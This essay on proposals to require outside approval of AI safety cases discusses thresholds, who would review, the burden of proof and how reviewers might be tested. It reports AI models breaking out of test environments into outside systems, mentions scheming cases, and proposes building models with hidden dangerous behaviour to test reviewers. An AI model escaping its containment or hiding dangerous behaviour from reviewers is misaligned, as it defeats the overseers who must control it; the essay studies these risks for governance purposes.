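The larger gaps concern what happens at a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that OpenAI hasn't specified the first cutoff or the evidence a developer would need to pass the monitoring check. OpenAI also hasn't named who would review the evidence or who could order a pause. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Though harsh on the principle, that criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because nobody can enforce a limit without a specified cutoff and someone with the authority to apply it.

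### Who could do the reviewing?

Britain's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to approve safety cases because it has three years' experience of testing frontier models. But on 12 October 2026 it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to work with companies on good technical practice that could later inform formal standards. It agrees with OpenAI that the danger now starts earlier, during development.

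The Institute could not impose an approval rule. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Even with new powers, Britain would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

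| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would judge? | Could they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule Westover describes | Make a convincing safety case before deployment | Outside auditors | Yes, and development too |
| OpenAI's plan from before Amodei's June essay | Undergo outside evaluation | An evaluator | No |
| Anthropic's June plan | Pass required technical tests | The government | Yes |
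| OpenAI's November proposal | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| The Institute's October statement | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | No |

### The case for requiring approval

The best argument for the rule is that it would put the burden of proof on the developer. The evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, and then the side with the burden of proof loses. Anthropic, for example, spent more than nine months unable to show that the biological risk from its models was either low or high. A model like that would go ahead if critics had to prove it dangerous, but if the developer had to prove it safe, it would wait until the developer found better evidence or added safeguards that made the question less important.

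The rule would also make it easier for a company to stop and fix a safety problem, because the company would have less reason to fear that careless rivals would overtake it. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A rule that held its rivals to the same standard would have removed much of that disadvantage.

A reviewer shared by the companies could also see risks that each company has a reason to ignore. In the earlier example of two rival assistants, a reviewer who had to approve both would count the 25 deaths a year that the two assistants together add.

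These benefits depend on which companies the rule covers. An American law would not stop a Chinese developer from overtaking the companies that complied. Westover thinks the United States leads by several months, and that this lead is larger than it looks because Chinese developers draw heavily on American progress. If he is right, American companies could accept a short delay without losing their lead, but reviewers could not hold back American models indefinitely without an international agreement. Westover lists pausing for too long among his lesser objections to the rule.

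### Release is not the only danger

Westover imagines a magic box that can detect whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks it would be a mistake to slow AI progress only when the box gave a warning. Even if the company never deployed a dangerous model, a thief could steal the algorithms behind it and build another. The warning would also come late, so Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes might not work as well as the driver expected.

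The incidents of 2026 support Westover's point about release. The models that broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems did so during tests, so a rule that applied only to release would not have prevented the break-ins. He adds that such a rule could discourage companies from releasing models, or from running tests in which a model might misbehave, and so leave people less aware of what AI can do.

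Supporters can answer most of this by requiring approval earlier, before development continues. OpenAI's thresholds apply to further progress, and its internal training guidelines already call for safety documentation before a training run continues. Reviewers could also demand evidence about security. But a safety case for one model does little to stop someone else from using a stolen idea to build a different one, so companies would need separate security rules for their research.

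Whether a review comes too late depends partly on where the threshold is set. Suppose a model's dangerous ability doubles every four months, and it takes three months to review a safety case and another month to act on a refusal. If training continues throughout, the ability will have doubled by the time it stops. Reviewers would therefore need to start when the model had half the ability they considered dangerous. But nobody has a scale on which "half as dangerous" has a clear meaning, so the safety margin would have to be generous.

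Westover also doubts that rivals or foreign governments would believe a company's promise to stop later. A company that pauses now shows that it is serious, which makes it easier to reach agreements with others. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is a good reason to doubt such promises. A law would help, because rivals would not have to trust the company's intentions, but legislators can also change their minds.

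### Would reviewers refuse a weak case?

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for the safety of a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to go on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Suppose, for illustration, that companies submit 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Reviewers approve 90% of the safe models and, because the arguments are hard to judge, 60% of the dangerous ones. That makes 72 safe models and 12 dangerous ones, so one in seven approved models is dangerous, compared with one in five before the review. The review has reduced the danger, but customers and governments may now trust all 84 models. If reviewers approved only 5% of the dangerous models, one in 73 approved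 models would be dangerous.

A supporter could reply that if nobody can make a convincing case, reviewers should refuse approval, and the rule would work as a pause. This is logically sound, but it assumes reviewers would be brave enough to refuse every leading company for months. The evidence is mixed. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case found it inadequate for a deployment decision, and METR has openly disagreed with Anthropic, but no release depended on either judgement. Reviewers might be more lenient if refusal meant stopping a project worth billions of dollars.

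Westover adds that without a clear standard, reviewers might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Regulators could publish the cases they had accepted and rejected, as courts publish judgements, so that companies could challenge inconsistent decisions. Regulators would have to leave out dangerous details, which would make some cases difficult to compare.

### What engineers in older industries would change

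Feakins, Habli and Morgan support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method behind it. Aerospace engineers think an engine is safe because they made careful decisions throughout its development. They test what happens when it hits a bird, but that is one step among many. AI developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers can't cite the record of older industries as a reason to use safety cases unless they adopt those industries' methods.

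A rule that requires approval only at the end has a serious problem, because by then the company has spent the money and made most of the important choices, such as what data to use and whether to adopt an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Reviewers could ask for more tests but could not easily ask for a different design.

Reviewers could instead follow one safety case from the start of design and decide at several points whether work may continue. Feakins and colleagues would probably object to a separate case for each stage. They criticise an earlier proposal for a "pretraining safety case" because problems at one stage can depend on decisions at another. They also think a company's organisation and culture matter more as its models become more capable, so reviewers would have to examine the company as well as the model.

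They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company already wanted to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

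Their answer works for a document that engineers use to improve a design, but it is less convincing when a company needs the document to release a product. Holden Karnofsky has described pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lack dangerous abilities, and an approval rule would put every company under that pressure. Reviewers could limit the damage if they had direct access to the test records and a duty to look for evidence against the case, but they could not remove the company's motive.

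Feakins and colleagues would also oppose turning good safety arguments into fixed standards, an obvious remedy for favouritism. They prefer regulators to set goals and let developers argue that they have met them, since fixed rules can't adapt to each system. Regulators would have to choose between a flexible standard that is hard to apply consistently and a rigid one that companies might satisfy without being safe. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the threshold, the reviewers' access and the amount of acceptable risk, but let developers decide how to argue that their systems are safe.

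### Can anyone define the system?

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026), by a PhD student among the University of York's safety assurance researchers, raises a more basic difficulty. Engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. They miss risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, and have to answer for things they can't control if they draw it too widely. They also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider only its intended use.

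Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI leads to unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that studies what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It is therefore unclear how to use the engineers' methods on advanced AI, or whether they work.

An engineer can describe a railway signal's operating conditions and expect the description to remain true, but a capable AI model may change its own conditions. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's models got out of the environment that was meant to contain them. People also deliberately misuse AI models, a danger that traditional safety cases mostly leave to security experts.

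One reply is that a company can include the boundary in its safety case. It could claim that the model cannot leave its test environment, and reviewers could ask skilled hackers to check. Those hackers might have found the weakness before OpenAI's models did. Companies can also choose narrower conditions, such as giving a model without internet access to a few known customers. This reply is strong when a model is clearly worse at hacking than its testers. It becomes weaker as models improve, because even if the testers found no way out, the model might still find one.

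### Simpler limits in the meantime

Westover would rather start with rules that don't require anyone to judge a safety argument. One would ban the use of AI models less than six months old for AI research. Another would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment. Westover ultimately wants an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely.

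These rules are easier to state than a standard for a good safety case, and they would slow research inside companies as well as releases. They are also crude. A six-month lag would apply to both harmless and dangerous models, and regulators would have to define AI research precisely enough to stop companies from calling it something else. The lag also wouldn't stop a company from selling the assistant in the bioweapons example to the public the day after finishing it.

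The two kinds of rule could therefore work together. A limit on research would slow the arrival of more dangerous models, and reviewers would decide which existing models people may use. Westover wants risk assessment to inform the pace of progress. He disagrees with supporters of the approval rule mainly about whether today's assessments are good enough to be the only restraint on it.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

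The most useful experiment would test the reviewers. Researchers could build some models with hidden dangerous behaviour, mix them with ordinary ones, and have a separate team write the best safety case it could for each. Reviewers would then decide which models to approve without knowing which were dangerous. If they approved 60% of the dangerous models, Westover would be right that approval means little. If they approved 5%, the case for the rule would be much stronger, although a model that becomes dangerous by accident may be harder to recognise than one made dangerous on purpose.

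Researchers could also give the same safety case to two groups of reviewers. If the groups often disagreed, that would support the worry about favouritism. Consistent decisions would suggest that reviewers can apply a flexible standard fairly. Neither experiment would recreate the pressure of a real decision, so researchers would also need to see whether an outside reviewer ever refused a leading company's most valuable model and whether the refusal held.

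Evidence about incidents would help to decide at what stage companies should need approval. If most serious failures continue to happen during training, testing and internal use, a rule that applies only to release won't cover them. Security tests could show whether companies can protect their algorithms from theft. Westover cites researchers at a security start-up who got inside Anthropic in October as a sign that companies can't.

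Long's objection can be tested by checking whether developers can predict how a model will leave its intended conditions. Before each major test, a company could list every escape route it had considered, and outsiders could compare the list with what the model tried. If models kept finding unlisted routes, reviewers would have little reason to trust a safety case that relied on containment.
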